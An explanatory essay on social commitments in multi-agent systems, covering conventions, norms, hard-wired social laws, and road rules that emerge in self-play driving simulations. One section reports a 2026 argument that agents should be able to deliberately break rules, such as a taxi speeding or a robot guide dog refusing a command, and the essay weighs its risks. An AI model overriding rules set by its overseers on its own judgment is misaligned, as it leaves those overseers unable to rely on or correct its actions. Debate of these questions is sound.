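# How multi-agent systems represent social commitments: implicit in behaviour or explicit in symbols

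## Social commitments, and what it means to represent one

A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another. The agents may be programs, robots, people, or firms that act as a single party. Each relies on what the others will do, and much of that reliance rests on social commitments, the things that one agent owes another. People who build such systems disagree about how to represent these commitments. Some design or train the agents to behave as the commitments require, without stating the commitments explicitly. Others have the agents keep a record of their commitments that they can consult, mention and argue over.

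Two cars arriving at an intersection form a small multi-agent system. One is on the main road, and the other is on a side road with a stop sign. The side-road car stops, lets the other car pass, and then crosses. By doing so, it keeps a commitment to the other driver, and it could represent that commitment in at least three different ways.

An engineer may have built a car to stop at a stop sign and wait for traffic to clear. The camera detects a red octagon, a circuit applies the brakes, and the brakes release once nothing is moving on the main road. No part of the car represents another driver or any claim that another driver has.

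Or the car may have learned to wait. Its engineers trained a neural network on many simulated crossings, rewarding progress and penalizing collisions, and the network learned to slow the car where side roads meet main roads. The engineers wrote no rule about stop signs, and nobody could point to one in the network.

Or the car may hold a rule, such as "a car at a stop sign owes passage to any car on the main road". It infers from its camera data that it is at a stop sign, and waits because the rule applies. Such a car could also radio the other car that it is waiting, or work out that an ambulance coming up behind changes the situation. On an ordinary day, someone watching from the pavement might see no difference between the hard-wired car, the trained car and the rule-holding car.

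### What one agent owes another

Munindar Singh's *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (1999) defines a social commitment as a relation between three agents and a condition. Much later work on multi-agent systems builds on this definition. The debtor has a commitment to the creditor to bring about or maintain the condition, which in this case is that the main-road car gets through unhindered. The third agent is a group to which both belong, and it settles disputes between them according to its norms, much as a court of appeals would. For the two cars, this group is a country's road users, together with its traffic law and judges.

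"Commitment" had an older meaning in artificial intelligence that still causes trouble. Planning researchers in the 1970s used it for an agent's commitment to its own plan, and recommended making as few such commitments as possible to keep options open. A driver who has decided to turn left at the next corner has a commitment in this private sense, but doesn't owe the turn to anyone. *Commitments in multiagent systems*, a later essay by Singh, uses an airline to show how far private and social commitments can differ. The airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to all 120 passengers, yet it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. It expects that enough of them will miss the flight, and pays compensation when they don't.

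The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi, who has long argued with Singh about this, ties commitments much more closely to what the parties believe, want and intend. Singh answers with the example of a friend who promises him a lift to the airport and then forgets. The friend has violated a commitment, and anyone can see this without knowing his state of mind. This matters here because if commitments existed only in minds, a commitment that no agent represents would be impossible by definition. The example supports Singh's view of how commitments are broken more than his view of how they begin, since the friend had the promise in mind when he made it, and a hard-wired car never has a promise in mind. If that car is a debtor, it is one because of the group it drives in. Singh allowed for this in 1999, when he held that agents acquire some commitments simply by belonging to a group.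 In the later essay he is stricter, tracing every commitment to something the debtor communicated and classing duties that a designer inserts by fiat as obligations instead. The hard-wired car can therefore have commitments only in the broader 1999 sense.

Conventions look a lot like commitments, and the two often occur together. The philosopher David Lewis worked out the best-known account of convention in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still describes it as arguably the received view. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and more than one way of doing so would serve. The two drivers face such a problem. Suppose that crossing first is worth 2 to a driver, that crossing second is worth 1, and that both get nothing if both go or both wait. With the side-road car's payoff written first, the possibilities are these:

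| | Main-road car goes | Main-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Side-road car goes** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Side-road car waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the same payoffs for two callers who are cut off and must settle who rings back. Drivers who guess independently do badly. Neither has a reason to change their odds only when each goes two times out of three, and each then earns just 2/3 on average because they so often both go or both wait. A real crash is far worse than a payoff of zero, which makes guessing worse still. A public cue that picks one driver to go and one to wait prevents both outcomes. With that cue, a driver who is on the main road half the time earns 1.5 on average.

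A regularity of this kind, such as "the car at the sign waits", is a convention on Lewis's definition if five things are true of it in the population:

- everyone conforms to it;
- everyone expects the others to conform;
- everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
- everyone wants full conformity, so long as at most one person is failing to conform;
- some rival regularity would have served as well, in the sense that everyone would want full conformity to that one if at most one person were failing to conform to it.

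These five things must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Nobody needs to have agreed to anything. The clause about a rival regularity is there because conventions are arbitrary. For example, main-road cars could just as well have waited for side-road cars.

The list includes nothing about what people owe each other. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor both objected that Lewis had left out the idea that people should follow conventions. Lewis had anticipated this, and argued that conventions tend to become norms because someone who breaks one acts against other people's wishes as well as his own, so they will blame him. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, because rational agents could in principle keep up a Lewis convention without treating it as a norm or reproaching anyone. If she is right,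 two machines could settle into a pattern of going and waiting, each because the other does, without either being the other's debtor or creditor.

Tyler Burge raised a different objection to Lewis. He imagined an isolated people with a single language who believe, for religious reasons, that no other language is possible. Burge argued that their language is still conventional, so its arbitrariness must lie in their situation rather than in their beliefs about it. On his view, agents can take part in a convention without representing it as one, so much simpler agents than Lewis had in mind can have conventions.

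A social norm requires more of people than a convention does. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know the rule, know which situations it covers, and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps under threat of a sanction. These conditions matter because norms typically govern situations in which interests partly conflict and people can gain by cheating. People who say that one "ought" to drive on the right mostly mean that it would be foolish not to, whereas people who say that one ought to cut the cake into equal slices mean that there is a duty to be fair.

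A good practical way to tell a convention from a norm is to look at what happens after a breach. Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, compare two pedestrians. One breaks a convention by walking on the wrong side of a crowded pavement and promptly bumps into people, so the penalty comes from the environment. The other breaks a norm by stopping in the middle of the street to greet a friend. People can walk round him, so he may face no penalty until somebody tells him to move aside. Rolling through a stop sign in front of an oncoming car can bring a collision, a blast of the horn and a legal fine. The norm of stopping applies to every car at every such sign, whereas the commitment holds only between the two drivers, for the few seconds the main-road car takes to pass.

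Game theorists use "commitment" in another way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses. A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window, in full view of her opponent, has used a commitment device, because she can no longer swerve. Milder devices leave the option in place but penalise it, for example by making her forfeit a deposit. A device may help an agent keep a social commitment, but it is not itself one, since the driver owes her opponent nothing. The debtor in a social commitment, by contrast, can usually still break it. When a designer makes the breach impossible, researchers call this regimentation. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a school that puts up a barrier to prevent parking at its gate.

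### Explicit and implicit commitments

Singh calls a commitment explicit if at least one agent represents it, and implicit if none does. An explicit commitment can therefore come up in what the agents say to each other, for instance in a promise, a reminder or a complaint. An implicit commitment corresponds to habits of interaction, which produce the right behaviour without any agent having to reason about it.

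His example is the commitment not to break into a line at a bus stop. People waiting for a bus do not announce that they will respect the order of arrival. They go and stand behind the last person. Then somebody pushes in, a voice from the back points out that there is a queue, and the commitment has become explicit. Singh concedes that discussion can turn an implicit commitment into an explicit one in this way, and that the line between them is therefore a fine one. He thinks the distinction worth keeping anyway. (Castelfranchi uses the same phrase for something else: he calls a commitment implicit when one agent expects something of another and the other does not deny it.)

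Singh also describes implicit commitments as common knowledge, even though no agent represents them. He is drawing on K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra, who in 1986 studied what the processes in a computer network can learn from one another. They ascribed knowledge from outside, so that a process knows a fact if the fact holds in every course of events that would look the same to that process, whether or not it stores anything about the fact. Messages that may take any length of time to arrive can never create common knowledge. For example, a driver who waves another on cannot be sure that the other saw the wave. A nod in reply settles that, but the nodder cannot be sure that the first driver saw the nod, and no number of further nods removes this kind of doubt. However, anything that was true of the whole system from the start is already common knowledge. If every car on the road comes out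 of the factory stopping at stop signs, then in this thin sense all of them know it without exchanging any messages.

Taken literally, the definition of "explicit" is very easy to satisfy, because only one agent has to represent the commitment. A human on the main road who thinks "he has to wait for me" makes the commitment explicit, even if the car at the stop sign is just a camera wired to a brake. Singh also counts groups as agents, so a legislature that wrote the rule into a traffic code would have made every stop-sign commitment in the country explicit. Designers disagree about what happens inside the cars, so it is better to ask whether each agent represents its own commitments.

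### What it takes to represent something

An observer can aptly describe an agent as following a rule that is not represented inside the agent. Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that a rival programmer described as thinking it should get its queen out early. The description was apt and useful to anyone about to play against the program, but nothing stored in the program meant "get the queen out early". The early queen moves resulted from many other procedures working together. Similarly, "that car respects the right of way" may be an apt description of the hard-wired car even if nothing inside the car represents the right of way.

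Dennett (1983) distinguished three ways in which information can be present in a system, and *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) defends the distinction. Information is explicit when the system contains a structure that stands for it and a mechanism for reading that structure. It is implicit when it follows logically from what is explicit, and tacit when it is built into how the system works. Suppose a car's memory holds the times at which two other cars reached an intersection. The times are explicit, but which of the two arrived first is implicit until the car compares them. If the car also has a circuit that brakes at red octagons, the rule about stop signs is at most tacit in it.

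Singh and Dennett use "implicit" differently. For Dennett, something is implicit if it follows from stored premises. What Singh calls an implicit commitment is tacit in Dennett's sense, if it is present in the agents at all.

David Kirsh thought people's intuitions about explicitness were muddled. In *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), he proposed judging explicitness by how readily a system can use information, rather than by what is written down. On his account, information is explicit to the degree that the system can get it immediately, without a search or calculation whose length depends on the case. A traffic code stored as a million characters of text contains the stop-sign rule, but a car that needs ten minutes to find the rule does not have it explicitly when it reaches the junction. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a middle position, which keeps some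 requirement on structure and treats explicitness as a matter of degree.

Psychologists have mostly used a different test. They count knowledge as explicit if a person can put it into words, and as implicit if she cannot (Kirsh 2009, *Knowledge, explicit vs implicit*). Singh's remark that explicit commitments can feature in communication is close to this idea. But the two tests can give different results, since a car might consult a stored record of its commitments every time it stops and have no radio to communicate them.

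Researchers also differ on how broadly to apply the word "representation". A female cricket finds a male by his song. Her hearing tube best carries the frequency that males of her species sing at, and each burst of song turns her towards its source and sets her walking. The philosopher Andy Clark did not think this involved an internal representation, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots on similar lines, drew a similar conclusion. Spitzer disagrees. She argues that any system that obtains and uses information about its surroundings must contain something that conveys the information, and that this is a representation, if only a tacit one. By her standard, the hard-wired car represents the stop sign. Showing that it also represents the commitment would take a further argument, because a signal that correlates with red octagons carries no information about who has a claim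 on whom.

People also hold many of their rules tacitly. Bicchieri stresses that they often follow norms without thinking, and she treats the beliefs behind such behaviour as dispositions, which may come to light only when something upsets them. Someone who routinely tells the truth may never have considered whether he would continue among habitual liars until he is asked or finds himself among them. The bus queue works the same way, which suggests that an agent can hold the same commitment tacitly at one moment and explicitly at the next.

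Representations can also be symbolic or distributed. A symbolic representation is made of discrete parts, each of which stands for something by an arbitrary link (the word "dog" does not look like a dog) and can combine with others to form new expressions. A system with symbols for "owes passage to", "this car" and "that car" can represent either car as owing passage to the other. A distributed representation is spread over many units of a network, none of which stands for much by itself. Under Kirsh's test, a symbolic representation is not necessarily explicit, and a distributed one is not necessarily tacit. For example, a trained network might represent the fact that the car on the left has priority as a pattern of activity across thousands of units, and later stages of the network might use that pattern at once. The information would then be ready for use even though nobody could read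 it as a sentence.

Two questions divide the people who design and study such agents. The first is how to tell whether an agent, such as a car waiting at a stop sign, is keeping a commitment at all, and if so, whether it represents that commitment. The second is when the flexibility of explicit commitments justifies the extra work they require. Someone has to write them down, and the agents have to store them, keep them up to date and spend time reasoning about them. Singh conjectured that as groups become established, their dealings become routine and their commitments become implicit, which makes the groups more efficient but less flexible.

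## Commitments built in by the designer

The hard-wired car waits at the stop sign because an engineer decided before it was built that it would. Defenders of this approach think that is enough, because the designer can work out once, without time pressure, who gives way to whom, and the cars then only have to behave accordingly.

Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea into a theory in the early 1990s. One of their examples was a planned building at Stanford, where members of a department would each program some of about a hundred mobile robots. A single programmer could in principle control every robot, but would have to revise all the programs whenever a robot joined or left. If everyone programmed independently and left the robots to settle conflicts as they arose, the robots might have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social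 laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed something in between. The designers fix a few restrictions in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. Each programmer obeys this set of restrictions, called a social law, and counts on the others to do the same.

### What a social law does

In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz (1995) model each agent as being in one of a finite number of states. In state s, an agent can physically perform any action in a set A(s), and the outcome depends on what all the agents do at once. A plan picks one action for each state. It guarantees a goal if the agent will reach it whatever the other agents do. Often no plan can guarantee anything. For example, if a car waiting at an intersection may pull out at any moment, no other car has a plan that guarantees a safe crossing.

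A social law replaces each set of actions A(s) with a subset A′(s). Every agent loses some options, but its plans only have to work against what the others may lawfully do. Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law useful if, for any two states the designer cares about, every agent has a legal plan that is sure to take it from one to the other. Moses and Tennenholtz add that every state must have at least one legal action and that an agent must always be able to tell which actions are legal, so a law cannot depend on anything the agent cannot detect.

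A designer can easily restrict agents too much. A ban on all movement would prevent every collision, but it would also keep agents from reaching their destinations. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for a good balance the golden mean problem.

Shoham and Tennenholtz tried out two laws on robots that move one cell at a time around a square grid. The first is for robots that cannot sense each other. All follow the same fixed loop through every cell without stopping, so they never collide and each eventually reaches every cell. But a robot cannot choose its route, and on a 100 by 100 grid it has to travel 9,999 steps to reach the cell just behind it.

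The other law assumes that robots can detect neighbours one cell away and that there are at most on the order of √n robots. It lays a coarse network of one-way streets over the grid. Robots travel along these streets, may turn only a small number of times, and leave the network only to enter the block that contains their target, where stricter rules govern their path. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the robots never collide, and that a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most t + 2n steps, plus an amount negligible next to n when the grid is large. A trip of n steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would if the robot were alone. It uses hardly any extra energy if the target is reasonably far away, since a waiting robot can switch its engine off. The robots can also choose where to go and in what order.

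People devised both of these laws by thinking about grids. Finding a useful law by computer is hard in general, because the problem is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but no known algorithm always finds one in polynomial time. The proof by Moses and Tennenholtz uses 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of a set of variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". They turn each condition into a goal that either of two agents might have. An agent reaches the goal by picking one part of the condition, perhaps "x" or "not z". If one agent picks "x" while the other picks "not x", both enter a failure state they can never leave. A law that works must leave a legal choice for every condition while never allowing both "x" and "not x", so any such law gives a solution to the original list. A fast way of finding laws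 would therefore also be a fast way of solving 3-SAT.

Some cases are much easier. Shoham and Tennenholtz found that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when an agent's state splits into a few components, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a handful of laws affect each component. *On the Automatic Synthesis of Social Laws for Mobile Robots* (Ben-Yitzhak and Tennenholtz, 1997) gives an algorithm that produces useful laws for any grid-like environment with obstacles, as long as blocking any one additional cell would not split the environment in two.

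### Giving way to the right

Suppose that two cars meet at a crossroads with no signs, both going straight on, and that the rule is to give way to the car on the right. Shoham and Tennenholtz write a constraint as a pair (a, φ), which forbids action a in every state where the condition φ holds. The obvious constraint is

(go, the crossing is occupied or a car is waiting on my right).

This isn't enough. If the car on the right may lawfully sit at the line all day, the car on its left has no guarantee of ever crossing. The robots on the grid had the same problem, and their law forbids them to stop unless the robot in front has stopped or another part of the law requires it. The cars need something similar:

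(wait, the crossing is clear and no car is waiting on my right).

Together, the two constraints give this table for a car at the line:

| What the car detects | What it can do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing occupied | go, wait | wait |
| Crossing clear, car waiting on the right | go, wait | wait |
| Crossing clear, no car waiting on the right | go, wait | go |

While running, the car needs only the first and last columns of the table. It matches what it detects to a row and does what that row allows. The designer needed the idea that one driver owes passage to another in order to fill in the table, but the car has no representation of that idea.

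If four cars arrive at the same moment, one on each road, each has a car on its right, so each waits. No car crashes and every car has a legal action, but none ever gets across, so the law is not useful. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that naive give-way laws quickly lead to deadlocks of this kind. All four cars detect exactly the same thing, so any fixed rule based only on what a car sees around it will make all four go or all four wait.

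The designer has to add something that differs from car to car. At junctions on the grid, robots enter in order of arrival, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. At the crossroads, this tie-break would send the north-south cars across first, past each other, and then the east-west cars. Order of arrival is still needed when cars don't arrive together, because if north-south traffic always had priority, an east-west car could wait indefinitely in heavy traffic.

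This repair makes the cars more complicated, because they now have to track when each car arrived and which way they are facing. If two cars' sensors disagree about which came first, both cars might still go at once. The designer can avoid these problems by changing the road instead, for example by adding traffic lights, which show different colours to cars that would otherwise be in identical positions.

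### Building the law into the road

A car can physically drive through a red light but not through a barrier. In terms of the table, a barrier shortens the list of what the car can do, whereas a law built into the car shortens the list of what it may do. The barrier is an example of regimentation by the environment. In *Regulated MAS*, Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013) credit Jones and Sergot with distinguishing regimentation from regulation, which leaves agents able to break a rule but tries to get them to choose not to. Noriega and colleagues comment that a constraint agents cannot violate looks less like a norm than like a law of physics.

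Regimentation is often easy in software. A chess server can reject an illegal move, and a bank's computers can refuse any payment that would overdraw an account. But as Noriega and colleagues point out, the bank cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than he has, because he does that outside its computers. It has to forbid such cheques and react to them, which is enforcement. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the choice between regimentation and enforcement as part of the designer's job, separate from deciding what the norms should be.

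A law built into the two drivers' cars does not restrain a stranger whose car lacks it, whereas a barrier stops everyone.

### Why leave the reasoning to the designer

One reason is that a designer has more time to deliberate than an agent does. A car doing 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in every second it deliberates, while its designer can spend weeks on the same question. Moses and Tennenholtz also proved that the golden mean problem is NP-complete in a general game-theoretic form. They infer that agents which can get into arbitrary conflicts will sometimes face computationally intractable negotiations, so it is better to keep them out of such conflicts.

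A built-in law also makes other agents predictable. Without a traffic law, a planner considering a left turn must either count a collision among the possible results or find out what every other car is about to do. With the law, Shoham and Tennenholtz observe, the planner can predict that the car will complete the turn. The main-road car relies on the side-road car in this way, even though neither has any record of a commitment. They exchange no signals that either could misread, such as an ambiguous wave or a garbled radio message. An inspector can learn how the car will behave at the crossroads by reading three rows of a table, and if there is a barrier, she doesn't need to look inside the car at all.

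### Exceptions

All this depends on the designer anticipating the situations that the agents will meet. Moses and Tennenholtz concede that this is not always possible, and say that a full social system must include ways of resolving the conflicts that still occur. As a partial remedy, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, propose looking for useful laws with as few constraints as possible. These give an agent the most freedom to change its behaviour when its abilities or goals change, without interfering with other agents.

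Designers can also check a law before any agent runs. Moses and Tennenholtz describe a procedure that works backwards from the goal. It first marks every arrangement of cars in which our car is already across. It then marks any arrangement from which our car's plan leads only to marked ones, whatever the other cars lawfully do, and repeats this step until no new marks appear. The plan works if every possible starting arrangement is marked. The deadlock fails this check because four waiting cars lead only to four waiting cars, so that arrangement is never marked. *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir et al., 2020) has a computer search through possible laws, verifying each candidate and using information from the checks to guide the search.

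Verification works well for finding consequences of a law that the designer overlooked, but much less well for finding parts of the world that the designer overlooked. If the model contains no ambulances, a law can pass every check and still leave a car blocking an ambulance.

Singh objects for a different reason: traditional computer science treats commitments as hard-wired and irrevocable, whereas he thinks the terms for revoking a commitment matter as much as the terms for satisfying it. If the main-road driver sees a traffic jam ahead, stops short of the junction and waves the side-road car across, then on Singh's account she has released it from its commitment, but the hard-wired car goes on waiting. Its designer could add a row to the table for waving drivers, but the car would then have to interpret gestures and could misread them. However, a driver coming down the main road at speed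 has good reason to want a commitment that the other car cannot cancel. Singh's objection therefore seems strongest where the creditor would willingly release the debtor.

An agent sometimes ought to break a rule that is still in force, and Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that intelligent agents should be able to do so deliberately. They distinguish four cases. If a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road in a 50 km/h zone merely to arrive sooner, this is direct disobedience, and it deserves the fine. If it speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency, this is a justified exception, and the authorities should waive the fine. Activists engage in civil disobedience when they openly post images that a platform bans, and accept the punishment, because they think the ban harms public health. A rich owner who has his car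 speed everywhere just to show that fines mean nothing to him is trolling.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that an institution record every breach, ask for the agent's reasons, check them against the evidence and respond accordingly. It would waive the emergency taxi's fine but keep the breach on file. It would punish the activists but treat their protest as a reason to review the rule. A platform that makes breaches impossible never receives that information. They also warn that regimenting what people do online can violate their basic rights. They object to replacing norms with constraints because nobody can list constraints for every situation except in small, controlled environments.

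A designer can answer part of this argument by writing foreseeable exceptions into the law. Another of the paper's examples is a robot guide dog that refuses the command to go forward because a car is running a red light. If the designer had written "obey, unless a vehicle is coming", the dog would have refused without disobeying anything. The argument for disobedience therefore concerns exceptions that nobody foresaw, where an agent has to recognise for itself that a rule is defeating its own purpose. That ability is also risky, because a taxi that can speed to a hospital can also speed for convenience. The two look the same to an onlooker, and the difference depends on whether the taxi's reasons are true. Slavkovik and colleagues chose conceptual analysis over building a trial system, so their paper has no evidence on how often agents' disobedience would be justified. They also accept that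 constraints are suitable for managing artefacts without agency, which arguably include a camera wired to a brake.

### Agents from other designers

The theory of social laws assumes that every agent obeys. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, consider this unrealistic for open systems such as electronic markets, where different parties build the agents, pursue conflicting goals and don't reveal how their agents work. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that some laws might be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer, and he examined which laws are stable.

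With the payoffs given earlier, a side-road car at the intersection does worse by going than by waiting when the other car goes, so its designer gains nothing by leaving the law out. On an empty road, however, a designer can get cars home sooner by having them ignore the speed limit. Laws like that need either enforcement or a device that physically limits the car's speed.

Sometimes the designer cannot work out a law in advance, because the agents' characteristics are not yet known or keep changing. Shoham and Tennenholtz raised this problem at the end of their paper and asked whether agents could then converge on a law by trial and error.

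## Commitments learned from experience without stated rules

Researchers have since trained driving programs in simulation to see whether agents can find a law by trial and error, and often the agents can. These cars have no stated rule for who gives way to whom, so they repeat whatever has worked. On this view, a commitment is a habit that a car keeps because it has worked and that other cars come to rely on. Whether such a habit is a commitment is a separate question, but it can serve many of the same purposes on the road.

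Learning is attractive because the designer has to foresee less than with a social law. Somebody still has to define good and bad outcomes, but the car can then practise in millions of situations that nobody listed.

### A yielding game

Suppose two cars reach a crossroads with no signs at the same moment, from neighbouring roads, so that one is on the other's left. As before, the payoff is 2 for crossing first, 1 for crossing second, and nothing for either car if both go or both wait.

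The cars don't know these payoffs. Each can detect which side the other car is on, and it stores four numbers. Two are its estimates of what going and waiting are worth when it is the car on the left, and two are the same estimates for when it is the car on the right. It picks the action with the higher estimate and tosses a coin if they are equal. After the encounter, it moves the estimate for the action it took halfway towards the payoff it got:

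new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (payoff − old estimate)

This is model-free learning because the car adjusts its behaviour by trial and reward, without building a model of the world or the rules. The four numbers determine its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does. For simplicity, every car runs a copy of the same policy and pools its experience with the others, an arrangement researchers call self-play.

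If all the estimates start at 1, the first few encounters might go like this:

| Encounter | Car on the left | Car on the right | Payoffs (left, right) | Left's estimates (go, wait) | Right's estimates (go, wait) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | goes | goes | 0, 0 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| 2 | waits | waits | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | waits | goes | 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.75 | 1.25, 0.5 |
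| 4 | waits | goes | 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.88 | 1.63, 0.5 |
| 5 | waits | goes | 1, 2 | 0.5, 0.94 | 1.81, 0.5 |

In the first encounter, both coins come up "go". Going then looks worse than waiting, so both cars wait in the second encounter, which also earns nothing and leaves them tied again. In the third, the coins differ. The car on the left waits, the car on the right goes, and both do better than they expected. From then on, neither needs a coin, and they follow the convention that the car on the left yields.

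If the coins in the third encounter had fallen the other way, the car on the right would have ended up yielding, and that would have worked just as well. Lewis's definition of convention includes this arbitrariness. The habit is also stable. If the car on the left tries going in the sixth encounter, it earns 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned by waiting, and its estimate for going drops further. The car on the right loses out too, but its estimate for going is still well above its estimate for waiting, so it keeps going.

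Like the designer's tie-break at the crossroads, the habit depends on a difference between the cars that they can detect, but it doesn't have to be left and right. The cars could learn "the smaller car yields" or "the car at the stop sign yields" in the same way. The learning rule doesn't favour the sign over any other cue.

Shoham and Tennenholtz ran early simulations of this kind in 1997. Agents met in random pairs, and each switched to whichever action had earned it the most in total over its recent past. Populations settled on a single convention, although each agent learned only from its own encounters. Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), also had agents learn from repeated encounters with other members of a society. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau point out in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies* that this differs from learning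 repeatedly against the same player. Two neighbours who meet at the same corner every morning can develop a private arrangement, but a driver among strangers needs a habit that works with all of them. Sen and Airiau thought that norms that grow from the bottom up are typically more self-enforcing than social laws, which somebody has to enforce from above, and the yielding game supports this view.

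Later work improved on the learning rules. Vouros (2015), in *The Emergence of Norms via Contextual Agreements in Open Societies*, notes that Q-learners, which use a more general version of the update in the yielding game, were more efficient in previous studies than agents that followed the highest total reward. But these games were still simple, with only a few actions. A driver must choose how hard to brake or accelerate several times a second, using far more information than "left" or "right", so the driving experiments replace the four numbers with a neural network.

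### Road rules from poor eyesight

Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, wanted to know which features of a simulation lead cars to invent road rules. They gave each car a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for hitting another car or leaving the road. When two cars collided, both paid the full penalty, and nobody tried to decide whose fault it was. At every step a car also paid a little for abrupt changes of action, and

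(1/T) × (distance still to go ÷ distance at the start),

where T is the number of steps in a run. A car that sits at the line for the whole run therefore pays 1/T at each of T steps, or 1 in all, which is as much as the penalty for a crash. The cars can't solve their problem by parking. Nothing in the reward mentions lanes, traffic lights or right of way.

Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated LiDAR, which measured the distance to the nearest object in many directions, up to 50 metres away. The cars could compare the last five readings to judge how fast others were moving. Pal and colleagues made the sensor unreliable by blanking out a random share of its rays at every step.

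One study measured right of way at an intersection copied from a real one, where the car that arrives first should leave first. By the end of training, the cars followed this order 85.25% of the time (± 8.9 percentage points). Some of this doesn't require giving way, because a car that arrives well ahead of another will usually leave first anyway. However, the share rose during training, so at least some of the behaviour seems to be learned.

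The cars received each traffic light's signal as one of three numbers, with no colour attached and no penalty for ignoring it. Pal and colleagues had to watch a trained policy drive to find out which number it treated as red. A car that trained alone did not need the lights. Cars ran the lights less often if they had trained in denser traffic or had noisier sensors. A car with a clear view can cross on red when there is a gap, but a car that can't trust its view of the gap does better to follow the light.

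Similarly, cars that lost 25% or 50% of their LiDAR rays kept to lanes more consistently than cars with perfect sensors, although those that lost 75% could no longer learn properly. When Pal and colleagues let cars send a one-bit message to the car behind, the cars relied on the message more as their sensors got worse. The cars also sorted themselves into fast and slow lanes on a one-way highway. The fast cars ended up on the right, whereas people usually overtake on the left in countries that drive on the right.

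### Sixteen hundred million kilometres of practice

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) took the same idea much further. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network, trained without human driving data, controls every road user, from pedestrians to lorries. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

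Each road user observes the positions and speeds of others nearby, but not their destinations or rewards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every driver its own random mixture of rewards, so some are cautious, some tend to run lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. They also made up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles, and had up to 10% brake hard for no reason. A policy trained among these drivers can't rely on others to give way.

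Without scripted lessons, the cars learned to merge in turn, get through junctions without lights and clear gridlock. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set all the drivers to be careful, they averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The same policy outperformed the best previous systems on three benchmarks, including one in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with its own rule-based traffic. On three sets of CARLA routes, its stop-sign violation rates were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.03, compared with 0.03, 0.58 and 0.10 for CARLA's built-in driver.

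*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* is inconsistent about whether training rewarded stopping at stop signs, so it is unclear whether this behaviour emerged from practice alone. The main text lists penalties "for running red lights or stop signs". The appendix, which defines each part of the reward, describes the penalty as one for crossing a stop line at a red light, and the formula mentions only a "stop-line violation" without defining it. The conference version keeps the red-light wording in its appendix.

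The results suggest that the penalty covered stop signs. CARLA records a violation even when a car rolls past a stop sign on an empty road, where stopping delays the car without preventing a collision. A policy trained without a penalty would have no reason to stop there, so a violation rate near zero would be surprising. If this is right, Gigaflow's cars learned to stop because a designer penalized them for not stopping. Much of how they yield to one another at unmarked junctions is still learned, but the stop-sign figures are not evidence that cars can learn what a sign means without such a penalty.

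### Sixty-three encounters at a stop line

A group at the University of Tartu has since tried something close to the missing experiment. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) set out to build a system like Gigaflow on a detailed map of Tartu, where they eventually hope to run a real car. They also noticed the conflicting statements about stop lines. In their own training, they penalised cars for crossing a red light but not for crossing a stop line. Their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu, and they wanted cars to stop only when there was someone to yield to. The cars could detect the lines and observe the exact positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.

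Sisask and colleagues then constructed 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. Copies of the trained policy drove both cars. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the encounters and the car at the stop line in only 41%.

The split was 37 encounters to 26. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the stop line seems to have had little to do with who went first. To check, Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from both cars and ran the encounters again. Only one outcome changed. Oddly, a side-road car that had gone first when it could detect its stop line now waited.

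The other 62 encounters came out the same way both times, though, so the outcomes weren't random. Something else in the scene must have determined them, perhaps a small difference in distance or speed. The cars had learned a way to share the road that worked among themselves without using the feature human drivers would have looked for first.

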